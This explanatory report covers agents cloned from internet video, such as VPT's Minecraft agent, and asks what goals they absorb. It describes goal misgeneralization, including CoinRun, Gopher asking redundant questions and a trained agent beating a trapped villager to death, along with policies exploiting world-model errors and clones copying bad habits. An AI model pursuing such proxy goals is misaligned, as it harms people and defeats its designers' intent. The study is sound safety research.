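# Agents learned from internet video and the goals they may absorb

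## How a policy is learned from video, and what having a goal means

Some AI agents learn to act from recordings. Their developers collect footage of people playing video games, working at computers or handling objects, train a neural network on it, and then let the network play, click or move a robot arm by itself. The main attraction is that the internet already holds video of people doing a vast range of everyday tasks, while robot data is slow and expensive to collect. The approach also raises the safety question of what goals, if any, the agent learns. It might come to pursue the same goal as the people in the footage, a different goal that happened to look the same on screen, or nothing that counts as a goal.

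Raw video leaves out much of what a learner needs. According to *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy, Tan et al., 2024), it has no action labels (which key the player pressed, which way the joint turned), no reward labels to indicate how good the behavior was, no goal labels, and no record of touch or force.

A player of Minecraft, a game in which people dig up and reassemble a world of blocks, might always chop wood first. Wood makes planks, planks make a crafting table, and the table is needed to make most of the game's tools. A recording shows the tree getting closer, the trunk cracking and a log dropping out, but it doesn't show that the player was holding down a mouse button, or why they were chopping wood. The player may want a pickaxe or a wooden house, may be following a beginner's guide, or may just always start that way.

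### From footage to actions

A policy is the function that maps what an agent has observed so far to its next action. In a game, screen frames go in and probabilities over keypresses and mouse movements come out. The most direct way to get a policy from recordings is behavioral cloning: developers train it to predict the next action of the demonstrator, the person (or program) whose recorded behavior serves as training data. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimize

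$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t),$$

where $o_1, \dots, o_t$ are the observations up to time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the demonstrator took. An action to which the policy gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. With enough data the minimum lies at the demonstrators' own frequencies: if nine players in ten walk to the nearest tree in a given situation, the best clone does so nine times in ten. Nothing in the formula refers to wood, tools or winning. It scores resemblance, one action at a time.

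Reinforcement learning scores outcomes instead. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and training raises the expected sum $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A designer who wants wood can reward the agent for gathering logs, but the first log is hard to get. Even an agent already facing a tree needs 60 attack actions in a row to gather one, and *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) puts a random policy's chance of managing that at $(1/2)^{60}$, about one in a quintillion. Learning from footage of people chopping trees gets the agent past this point, but cloning needs the actions $a_t$, and footage supplies only the observations. Developers have found three main ways to deal with the missing actions.

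One way to learn a policy from video is to infer the actions that the video doesn't record. An inverse dynamics model estimates which action the player took at a given moment, using frames from before and after it. In Minecraft, for example, if a log pops out two seconds later, the player was almost certainly pressing the attack button. Baker and colleagues trained such a model on a small set of recordings with logged keypresses, used it to add inferred actions, called pseudo-labels, to a large body of web video, and then trained a policy to imitate the labeled video. Labeling is easier than imitation because the labeling model can use later frames, whereas the policy has only past frames and, as Baker and colleagues note, has to infer what the player intends. The pseudo-labels don't include the player's reasons for each keypress. Some systems do without real keypresses and learn latent actions,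 which are codes for whatever changed between two frames. These codes can capture irrelevant changes. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, give the example of a clip in which a robot gripper pushes a block while the camera pans and a windmill turns. A code trained only to reconstruct the clip can capture all three motions. Latent actions also still need to be mapped to the controls of a particular body, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

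Developers can also use video to train a world model, which predicts what an agent will observe next, usually given an action. A policy can then learn by reinforcement inside those predictions (imagination training), without touching the real game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent that combines this with cloning. Its developers train the world model on video, only a small part of which needs action labels, then add a cloned policy and a model of the reward, and finally improve the policy on imagined experience. A KL penalty, which grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of the cloned version, keeps it close to the demonstrators. Because imagination training optimizes a reward the designer chose, the policy can end up better than the players it started from. Errors in the world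 model can also make it worse, a risk that cloning alone doesn't carry. They compound along the paths the policy chooses, and Wu and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit them. For example, if imagined trees wrongly dropped logs after one blow, reinforcement would favor a single blow.

The remaining route starts from a model that generates video. A world model that takes an action as input is not yet a policy, since something else has to choose the action. But a generator that continues a clip with no action input has to predict what the person on screen will do as well as how the blocks respond. McCarthy and colleagues say that video prediction implicitly models the distribution of behaviors in its training data. Shown the opening seconds of a new Minecraft world, a generator trained on the wood-first player should continue with chopping. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From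 World Models to World Action Models*, describe several ways to get actions out of such a model. In the simplest, the generator predicts the coming frames and an inverse dynamics model infers the actions that would produce them. Other systems generate frames and actions jointly. Robotics researchers call this family world action models. Some members don't fully generate the frames and instead pass the generator's internal features to a policy, which takes less computation but is harder to inspect. Zhang and colleagues caution that it may be unclear from these features whether the policy relies on a meaningful forecast or on something that only correlates with the task.

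### Four things a clone could take over

In the behavioral sense, a goal is an outcome that an agent keeps bringing about when its surroundings change, whatever happens inside the agent. The change of surroundings matters because almost any routine looks purposeful in the place where it works. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar definition, in which behavior in some setting is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well there. The agent needs no internal representation of the goal or "desire" to reach it, and several goals may fit the same behavior.

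The wood-first player could pass on at least four things. A skill is an ability that can serve any purpose, such as lining up the cursor with a trunk and holding the button until the log drops. A habit is a response to a familiar situation, such as chopping at the start of a game whether or not the wood has a use. A preference over outcomes is a tendency to bring about some states of the world rather than others by whatever means are available. Finally, the policy might contain an internal search, a computation that predicts the results of possible actions and selects the one that best serves some objective.

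It is hard to tell a habit from a preference in ordinary footage, but altered scenes could show the difference. For example, a clone could start one game with plenty of logs in its inventory, and another in a treeless desert beside a chest full of logs.

| What the clone took over | Starts with plenty of logs | No trees, logs in a chest |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of chopping first | Chops anyway | Wanders, or hits whatever is nearby |
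| Preference for having more wood | Chops anyway | Empties the chest |
| Preference for having tools | Starts crafting | Takes logs and crafts |

When the clone has logs in its inventory, the habit and the preference for wood produce the same behavior, so we could not distinguish them from that scene alone. All of these predictions also assume that the clone has the necessary skills, since one that never learned to open chests would fail in the desert whatever it preferred.

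Search is harder to detect from behavior. A policy that crafts immediately may have compared several plans, or it may have been trained on enough footage of players with full inventories to respond correctly without comparing any. Knowing whether the demonstrator planned doesn't resolve this, because a person who planned and a person who followed a guide can leave identical recordings. Researchers use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that does search for actions that serve an objective. Whether video predictors contain any is a separate dispute.

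There is a formal way to draw the line between habit and goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$: an "agent" that pursues some reward function $R$, and a "device" $d$ that just executes a fixed policy. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

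$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

If the agent explanation makes the observed paths more probable on average, the behavior counts as goal-directed. But the researcher chooses the weights $\eta$, so one who finds complicated routines plausible will see fewer goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behavior or by probing a model's internal states. That seems too strong for simple cases like the desert, where rival descriptions predict visibly different actions, but it is a good reason to be cautious about any single score.

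### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward or correct demonstrations competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. It requires a proxy, a goal that leads to much the same behavior as the intended one during training but to different behavior afterwards. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, for instance, the coin was always at the far end of the level during training, and the agent later ran to the end even when the coin was elsewhere.

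Suppose a designer wants a Minecraft agent that makes tools. If the agent gets stuck against the first tree in an unfamiliar forest, that is a failure of skill. If the designer rewarded collecting logs, and the agent strips the forest and never crafts anything, the reward was badly specified and the agent did what it was rewarded for. The failure is goal misgeneralization only if the designer rewarded making tools, the agent still knows how to make them, and in the new world it piles up wood instead. Shah and colleagues' definition requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. The categories can overlap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a designer may specify a goal imperfectly, and that even this imperfect goal may then generalize badly.

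Demonstrations can produce the same pattern without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values. Gopher coped with one unknown and with three. When there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering. A habit of opening with a question explains the result equally well, and their definition does not distinguish such a habit from a goal. As with the wood-first player, every demonstration began the same way, and none showed what to do when that first step was unnecessary.

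For a cloned policy, "correct" behavior can mean what the demonstrator would have done or what the designer wants. If the player would have skipped the chopping when they already had logs, a clone that chops anyway has generalized wrongly. If the player would have chopped regardless, the clone has copied the player accurately, and any fault in its behavior came from the player.

### Why the recording does not settle the goal

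Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover a reward function from behavior. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. With finitely many states, a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

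Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$, and $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the long-run value of each state. The condition means that no single departure from the policy leads to states with higher expected long-run value. Many choices of $R$ satisfy it, and $R = 0$ always does, so we can never rule out from behavior that an agent is indifferent to everything.

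Some of the ambiguity is harmless, such as the choice of units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid world to distinguish this from the ambiguity that matters. An agent always takes the shortest path to square x, and some of those paths run through square y. The agent might find only x rewarding, or it might also find y rewarding, but less so. Its behavior in the original layout fits both explanations, but moving the walls can distinguish them. In one rearrangement, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. The Minecraft player's case is the same, with the pickaxe as x and the wood as y. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely redesign the environment needs only a small number of experiments, growing with the logarithm of the number of states, to identify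 any reward that is not constant.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a related result for agents whose choices are partly random. Their behavior in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant, provided the reward stays the same throughout. Web footage fits these conditions poorly, because researchers can't put the player in an old video into a new environment, and a large collection combines thousands of players who wanted different things.

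All of this assumes that the demonstrator is good at pursuing their own goals. People make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this makes the problem much harder. They treat behavior as the product of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases. The recording of the wood-first player then also fits someone who has no preferences and follows a fixed routine, someone who values each act for its own sake, or someone who hates tools and is very bad at avoiding them. Observing the player in more environments does not rule out these explanations, and neither does a preference for simple explanations, because these are among the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that ruling them out takes assumptions about how people reason and what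 they tend to value, which observation alone cannot supply. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational, and a viewer who sees the chopping and guesses that the player wants a pickaxe will usually be right.

A neural network may not make the same guess. Shah and colleagues observe that when two functions fit the training data equally well, which one the network learns depends on its inductive biases (its built-in leanings toward some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random numbers that initialize it. So the footage doesn't determine what the player wanted, and even knowing that wouldn't settle what the clone will pursue. The clone is easier to study than the player, because researchers can restart it as often as they like in worlds they design. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness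 in Language Model Agents* (2026), such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if, among other conditions, the agent maximizes its utility optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments. A policy cloned from Minecraft videos is unlikely to meet either of these conditions.

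## Video PreTraining: a Minecraft agent cloned from online videos

In 2022, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI built the first agent to learn from web video on a very large scale, using a method they called Video PreTraining (VPT). They cloned a Minecraft policy from about 70,000 hours of footage. The agent uses a mouse and keyboard, as a person does, and takes 20 actions a second. Earlier Minecraft agents often had shortcuts, such as a single command that crafts an item. Without them, the agent has to open a menu and drag planks into the right squares to make a crafting table. This makes the game much harder for the agent, but it also means that ordinary footage shows exactly what the agent has to do.

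### From recorded keypresses to a clone

The researchers first hired contractors through a freelancing site, at $20 an hour, and asked most of them to play survival mode as they normally would. In survival mode, players start with nothing and have to gather or craft everything. A custom recorder saved the screen together with every keypress and mouse movement. The inverse dynamics model (IDM) learned from 1,962 hours of these recordings, including some for which the researchers had asked contractors to collect as much wood as possible.

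The IDM takes in 128 consecutive frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. Its first layer mixes each frame with the two before it and the two after it, which picks up small motions. An image network then compresses each frame, and further layers let every frame draw on any other frame in the clip, including later ones. For each frame, the model outputs a probability that each key was down, and probabilities for 11 sizes of mouse movement in each direction. Because frames near the end of a clip have few later frames to draw on, the researchers slid the window along the video 64 frames at a time and kept only the labels for the middle 64. Except at the very start and end of a video, every label draws on at least 1.6 seconds of footage on either side.

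On contractor recordings held back from training, the IDM got 90.6% of keypresses right and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements. Nobody could check it the same way on web videos, which have no logged keypresses and whose players choose their own graphics settings. But its labels were good enough to learn from, and a much cheaper IDM might have done as well. Baker and colleagues trained IDMs on different amounts of contractor data and cloned a policy from the labels of each. The policies learned to craft only when the IDM had trained on at least 10 hours of recordings, and to make crafting tables only when it had trained on at least 50. Beyond 100 hours, which would cost about $2,000 in contractor time, more recordings improved the policies little or not at all.

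Searches for Minecraft videos turned up about 270,000 hours. Much of it was unsuitable because it showed another game mode or had the player's face or a channel logo over the picture. The researchers paid workers to sort 8,800 frames into clean and unclean, trained a classifier on them, and kept about 70,000 hours of clean survival play. In a comparison of two small models trained with equal compute, the one trained on filtered video made about ten times as many crafting tables. The search terms also affected whose behavior the agent would copy, since phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" favor people teaching the opening of the game.

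The last step was behavioral cloning, using the IDM's labels instead of recorded keypresses. The network had 0.5 billion parameters and took about nine days to train on 720 GPUs.

### Why inferring an action is easier than predicting it

Suppose a player is standing between a tree and a pig. To predict the next keypress, we would need to know whether the player is hungry or short of wood, and even then they might stop to look around. If we can also see the next second of video, in which the view swings left and the pig gets bigger, we can tell without knowing the player's goal that they moved the mouse left and pressed the forward key. Baker and colleagues found that the IDM in VPT needed about a hundredth of the data that cloning needed.

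Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) examine the reasons in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*. One is that the inverse rule is simpler than the expert's policy. In a maze, an expert policy has to encode the way out from every square, which gets more complicated as the maze grows. The inverse rule is to subtract the old position from the new one, whatever the maze. A difference of one square to the right means the player pressed right. In their experiments, a linear classifier, one of the simplest models, learned this rule perfectly but never learned the expert's policy.

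Another reason is that the answer is less random. If $s$ is the current state and $s'$ the next one, then

$$H(a \mid s, s') \le H(a \mid s),$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the action $a$. Extra information can't increase uncertainty on average, and here it often removes nearly all of it. Morin and colleagues tested this on an open grid where the player had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. Any mixture of right and down moves was equally good. With few labeled examples, clones did worse as the expert's choices became more random, while policies cloned from an IDM's labels suffered much less.

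In the third experiment, which bears most directly on goals, Morin and colleagues changed the location of the maze's exit between runs. A clone that wasn't told where the exit was could not predict the expert's moves perfectly, even after seeing every possible transition. The IDM could, because a step to the right shows that the player pressed right, wherever they were heading. An IDM can therefore label an entire video correctly without recovering anything about what the player wanted.

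So where would a clone's goals come from, if it has any? Morin and colleagues prove that, with unlimited unlabeled video and a flexible enough network, cloning an IDM's labels produces the same policy as combining the IDM with a perfect video predictor:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \int h(a \mid s, s')\, v(s' \mid s)\, ds'.$$

Here $v$ predicts which state players move to next, and the IDM $h$ infers the action that gets them there. Almost all the information about what players tend to pursue is in $v$, while $h$ mostly describes the controls. For VPT, this suggests that the aims of the contractors who trained the IDM mattered little as long as its labels were accurate, and that the aims of the people in the web videos mattered much more.

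The IDM's advantage depends on the game. Across 16 simple video games, Morin and colleagues found that IDM labeling did much better than plain cloning in nine and little or no better in the others. The gap tended to be larger in games where characters move only when the player moves them, and smaller where momentum, gravity or moving platforms also affect movement. The rule for mazes also works only if the expert never walks into a wall, because a key press with no visible effect can't be inferred from the video.

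### What the untuned clone did

Baker and colleagues let the clone play 2,500 hour-long games in randomly generated worlds, with no reward and no instructions. It chopped trees, made planks from the logs, and sometimes made a crafting table. It also picked flowers and made dyes, hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, swam, killed the zombies that appear at night, and took rare items from chests in villages. It learned pillar jumping, a trick in which players rise on a column by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under themselves.

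The clone did many of these things rarely. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, or about one every five hours, while the contractors averaged 5.44 per hour. A proficient player needs about 50 seconds to make one from scratch, so the clone had plenty of time.

This gap doesn't show that the clone had little preference for having tables. Many players in the web videos presumably already had one and were doing something else. The test game also looked somewhat different from web footage, which may have made the clone play worse. Baker and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, a much smaller model with 71 million parameters did better than the larger ones and even made some wooden tools. They suggest that the larger models had fitted the visual quirks of web video too closely.

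Breaking tree trunks is the best candidate for a goal in the behavioral sense. Each world was new, so the clone had to find a tree in unfamiliar terrain, walk up to it and keep hitting it for three seconds, which takes more than a fixed sequence of keypresses. But the totals don't show that it chopped trees to get wood, or gathered wood to make tools.

The other behaviors are even harder to classify. Pillar jumping is clearly a skill, but players use it to climb out of holes or look around, and we would need to know whether the clone did it mainly when there was somewhere to get to. The clone might kill zombies to protect itself, or it might just hit whatever comes close at night. Testing it with a zombie stuck behind a fence could help distinguish the two. For eating, the obvious test is whether it eats when its hunger bar is full. A count of zombies killed or berries eaten fits either explanation,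 so it is best to treat these behaviors as habits until someone tests them under different circumstances.

Human players press no keys and don't move the mouse in 35% of frames, because they are waiting for something or getting a glass of water. Early versions of the clone did nothing far more often, in many cases more than 95% of the time. One plausible explanation is that standing still produces another frame like the last one, and players in the data usually stayed still after such frames. The clone would then get stuck in a pause that a human player would eventually end. Baker and colleagues deleted frames without actions from the training data, and the clone crafted more.

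Some of a clone's behavior comes from the format of its output rather than from habits or goals. An early design chose each key independently. Baker and colleagues give the example of a situation where half of all players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A network that chooses keys independently can do no better than give each of the four keys a 50% chance. It would then press a combination that some player used only one time in eight, and would press nothing one time in sixteen. Clones of this kind did often do nothing, even when their training data contained no frames in which players did nothing. An observer might have mistaken this for hesitation. The final version chooses most keys jointly.

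### Fine-tuning on different footage

Baker and colleagues trained the clone further on each of two narrower sets of recordings, which changed its behavior a great deal. The first set was about 3,000 hours of web video from the opening minutes of new games, found by searching titles and descriptions for words such as "new world" and "episode 1". The clone had already trained on these videos as part of the larger collection. The second was about 420 hours of recordings in which contractors had ten minutes to build a basic house from dirt, wood and sand. The table shows how many times more often each fine-tuned clone did certain things than the original did.

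| | Early-game videos | House-building recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Logs collected | 4.3 | 7 |
| Planks made | 6.1 | 59 |
| Crafting tables made | 2.5 | 213 |
| All crafting | 5.5 | 59 |

Training on the early-game videos made existing behaviors more common but added no new ones. After training on the house-building recordings, the clone also made wooden and stone tools, and it hunted animals and raided villages more often.

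OpenAI's announcement of VPT says the second clone sometimes did "some rudimentary shelter construction", which is weak evidence that it had taken over the goal of building a house. The clone mostly copied the preparation. Many contractors had spent their first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and mining stone for better tools, and these steps look much the same in every recording, whereas houses differ. If the multiplier of 213 applies to the 0.19 tables an hour given above, the clone made about 40 tables an hour, far more than building a house requires. This looks more like a very strong habit than a plan, although a clone that quickly forgot where it had put its last table might also keep making new ones. Building a house is also hard, so the clone may have favored finished houses but lacked the skill to build them.

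The two sets are hard to compare directly because the house-building recordings had real keypresses instead of inferred ones and came from the same version of the game that the researchers used for testing. Some of the improvement probably came from the clone getting used to how that version looks. The early-game footage had neither advantage, so its result shows that giving more weight to footage the clone had already seen was enough to increase its crafting several times over.

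### Steering with captions

In the main VPT experiments, the clone could not take instructions. Baker and colleagues tried to add this ability using the players' commentary. People who make Minecraft videos often announce their plans, such as "let's go chop some trees", and about 17,000 hours of the footage came with captions. The researchers cut these videos into 30-second pieces, used a language model to turn the captions around each piece into a vector, and fed that vector to a smaller version of the clone during further training. They could then give this model a sentence and see whether its behavior changed.

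The researchers tested seven sentences, each in 1,000 five-minute games. The clone traveled farther when the sentence was "I'm going to explore" or "I'm going to find water", and it gathered more seeds, wood or dirt when the sentence mentioned them. Sentences about picking flowers or hunting did not have similar success. The researchers also watched videos of the clone given "I'm going to make a house" and were not convinced that it was doing more than usual toward building one.

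In one test, Baker and colleagues opened a crafting menu for the clone, gave it materials, and supplied a sentence naming the item to make. The sentence had no significant effect. Given the materials for a stone pickaxe, the clone often made one even when the sentence named a wooden pickaxe, a worse tool. The researchers think it was making what players usually craft next with those materials.

That fits what the training rewards. A caption helps predict what the player will do only when the screen doesn't already make it clear. At the start of a game a player might explore or dig, so the words "I'm going to explore" are informative. A player with a crafting menu open and stone in their inventory will nearly always make the stone tool, whatever they are talking about. The clone could respond to captions in this way without having any goal that the captions activate. To show such a goal, it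 would have to reach the same outcome from unfamiliar starting points when given the same caption, including from ones where players normally do something else. The crafting test was a small version of this, and the clone failed it. Baker and colleagues call the steering too weak to be practically useful.

### Adding a reward

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the clone to get a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. To do this, it has to make wooden tools, then stone tools and a furnace, smelt iron ore, make an iron pickaxe, and finally mine three diamonds deep underground. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes.

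The agent got a reward for each item along the way. The reward was a base value divided by the number of that item a player would be expected to need. The base value was 1 for items in the wood and stone stage, 2 for those involving coal, 4 for iron and 8 for diamond. So each of the first eight logs was worth 1/8, a crafting table 1 and an iron pickaxe 4. Each diamond was worth 8/3 and each diamond pickaxe 8, with no limit on either. The agent played about 1.4 million games over six days.

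A KL penalty kept the policy close to the clone it started from:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \rho \sum_a \pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid o)\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}.$$

This term gets large when the new policy $\pi_\theta$ nearly stops doing something that the clone would often do. The weight $\rho$ began at 0.2 and shrank slightly after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, reaching about 0.03 by the end. The agent therefore had to stay close to human play early on, but could later depart from it to earn more reward. The penalty also replaced the usual bonus for random exploration. Where the agent had not yet learned which action was better, it behaved like a human player instead of pressing keys at random.

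| Starting point | Result |
|---|---|
| Untrained network | Almost no reward; some sticks from breaking leaves, no reliable log collection |
| Original clone, with penalty | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Early-game clone, with penalty | Every item; a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| Early-game clone, without penalty | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

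The best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players who had been told to get a diamond pickaxe made an iron pickaxe in 57% of games, found diamonds in 15%, and got the diamond pickaxe in 12%. Each result comes from a single training run, but the differences between the rows seem too large to be due to luck.

The failure without the penalty suggests that cloning had given the agent skills it did not yet use. The clone had seen players smelt iron and may have been able to do it given ore and a furnace, but it never got that far by itself. The first rewards came from logs and planks. Baker and colleagues think that while training improved those steps, it overwrote skills such as making a wooden pickaxe before the agent could be rewarded for them. With the penalty, the agent kept these skills until they became useful.

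It is less clear that the trained agent pursued a diamond pickaxe as an outcome. Each step had its own reward, so a policy could do very well by always going for the next item on the list. Rewards also lost 0.1% of their value with each action of delay. Players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, a delay that shrinks a reward to less than a ten-thousandth of its value. Training can therefore have given the early steps almost no credit for the diamonds at the end. The agent did look somewhat beyond the next item, since it learned to return to crafting tables it had placed earlier, but this too could be a habit copied from players and then strengthened.

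With the same reward, the agent's progress depended on which footage it had learned from. Baker and colleagues think the original clone got stuck at smelting because it was too unlikely to try smelting, even when it had ore and a furnace. The early-game clone got past this step, although its extra training used only videos from the original collection. In preliminary runs, an agent that started from the house-building clone earned rewards faster at first, but one that started from the early-game clone overtook it after about 800,000 games. Other researchers later retrained VPT with different rewards, and Dreamer 4 did its reinforcement learning in a learned model of the game instead of the game itself.

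### Extra logs and a villager under leaves

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, put the diamond-pickaxe agent into altered scenes. In one, it started with enough logs for a crafting table. If it chopped trees first purely out of habit, it would go to the trees anyway. On the first try, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them, and went off to chop more. But the researchers then needed over 500 games to see this happen again. In most of the others, the agent crafted with the logs it had and continued the task.

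That counts against the simplest habit, but it doesn't establish a preference for having tools, because the scene wasn't very unusual. The agent normally chops four logs and then starts crafting, so it had seen an inventory with a few logs in it hundreds of thousands of times. A rule such as "with logs in the inventory, craft" would produce the same behavior. The episode also shows the risk of small samples, since a researcher who had stopped after the first game would have reported the opposite result.

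In another test, the agent had an iron pickaxe and stood in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. It went for the tree in one game and the ore in the next, though a diamond earned over 20 times as much reward as a log. Jucys and colleagues present these tests as anecdotes, not as proof of any mechanism.

The agent's short memory limits what kind of goal it could have. It sees only the last 6.4 seconds, apart from faint traces of earlier frames, but its task takes three to ten minutes. It must therefore keep working out its goal, mostly from recent frames. Jucys and colleagues found that the network attends to the last few frames and to some earlier key moments, such as the message that appears when a player makes a stone pickaxe. They suggest these moments indicate which stage of the task the agent has reached, though they call this speculative. When they erased the memory after every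 frame, the agent barely managed to chop one log.

For their best-known result, they placed a brown-clothed villager, one of the game's peaceful computer-controlled characters, under tree leaves and kept it there with invisible barriers. In about 30% of games, the agent punched it to death, which takes around 20 blows. When villagers were free to move, they ran away and the agent stopped attacking.

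Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, but they also say that the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk, which is a different failure. An agent that misidentifies a villager while seeking wood still has the goal its designers gave it and has made an error of perception. In one game, the agent attacked the villager and then checked its inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree, and found the inventory empty. This is consistent with a mistaken attempt to get wood, but also with a routine of hitting brown things under leaves and then opening the inventory. It doesn't suggest that the agent had come to favor killing villagers. Jucys and colleagues tried blocking attacks when the policy was less than 99% certain of them. This saved the villager, but the agent then got stuck trying to dig through grass and could not finish its task.

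### Copying conduct along with skill

Baker and colleagues did not expect their Minecraft agents to cause direct harm, but they warned that as the method spread to other domains, developers would need to address problems seen in other models trained on internet data, "such as emulating inappropriate behavior". Minecraft players can, for example, spell out offensive messages in blocks. The researchers expected such messages to be so rare in the footage that the clone would be unlikely to reproduce them.

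That protection depends on the footage staying as it is. The house-building recordings made the clone raid villages more often, although the contractors were told only to build a house. Raiding a chest is normal play in Minecraft. Baker and colleagues had computer use in mind as the next domain, and FDM-1 later took it up. Common habits there include skipping warnings and reusing passwords. An IDM can label these actions as accurately as any others, and cloning gives them the same weight as good practice unless someone removes them from the data.

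## Open Pixels2Play: copying what players do without their reasons

In behavioral cloning, anything that reliably accompanies the demonstrator's action helps predict it, even if the demonstrator was responding to something else. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a person driving. The images include the dashboard, where an indicator light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The driver was braking for a pedestrian, but the network can predict the braking from the light alone. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so a network that relies on the light won't start braking. The same network drives well if its developers mask the dashboard.

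This is causal confusion, in which the imitator relies on something that accompanied the demonstrator's action but did not cause it. Tests on held-out recordings don't reveal it, because the light predicts braking just as well in those. de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared two policies, only one of which could see the car's recent path. That policy was better at predicting held-out human driving, but when it drove in the game, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions.

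In games, the easiest shortcut for a policy learning to imitate a player is often to repeat the player's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. At 20 actions a second, a player holding the forward key will almost certainly still be holding it at the next action. A policy that repeats the last action therefore gets most keypresses right without responding to anything in the game.

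### Recorded play from over 40 games

*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether larger models and more data reduce causal confusion. Its model, Open Pixels2Play (P2P), plays a range of 3D games, including Doom, Quake and several games on the Roblox platform. Experienced players recorded over 8,300 hours of play to train it, and the data include their real keypresses and mouse movements for every frame. VPT's training data had inferred actions, as did the data for *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), which extracted actions from public videos. Because P2P's actions were recorded, labeling errors would not explain a failure to learn the reasons for what players did.

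In a side experiment, Yue and colleagues first trained a model on public videos labeled with inferred actions, using about ten times as much footage as they had recorded. The model predicted players' actions better, but its scores in two simple test games barely changed.

P2P receives small screen images, an optional written instruction and its own previous actions. Without the previous actions, the model could not copy them directly, but it constantly changed what it was doing, whereas people hold a direction for several seconds or pause to look around. The researchers therefore kept the previous actions as an input. An earlier design trained on little data showed pronounced causal confusion. The researchers reduced it substantially by using more data and adding a network that turns the main network's output into key presses and mouse movements.

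### The toy braking problem

To study how a network gets past a shortcut, Yue and colleagues built a tiny version of the braking example. The policy sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three random numbers. The demonstrator brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. The researchers measured

$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, no light}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light}).$$

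A policy that follows the light has a negative $c$, and one that responds equally to the light and an obstacle has a $c$ of zero. A policy with a $c$ of 4.6 is about 100 times as likely to brake for an obstacle as for the light.

A linear network made no progress, although a linear rule can solve the problem. All the nonlinear networks learned roughly the right policy, and those with more layers learned it faster.

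They could do so because the recordings include frames where the light and the pedal disagree. The two usually agree, since obstacles last for several frames. But in the first frame of each obstacle, the driver brakes while the light is still off, and in the first frame after it clears, the driver stops braking while the light is still on. A policy that follows the light gets both frames wrong. More data provides more such frames, and a better network may make more use of them.

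### How much the model relies on the screen

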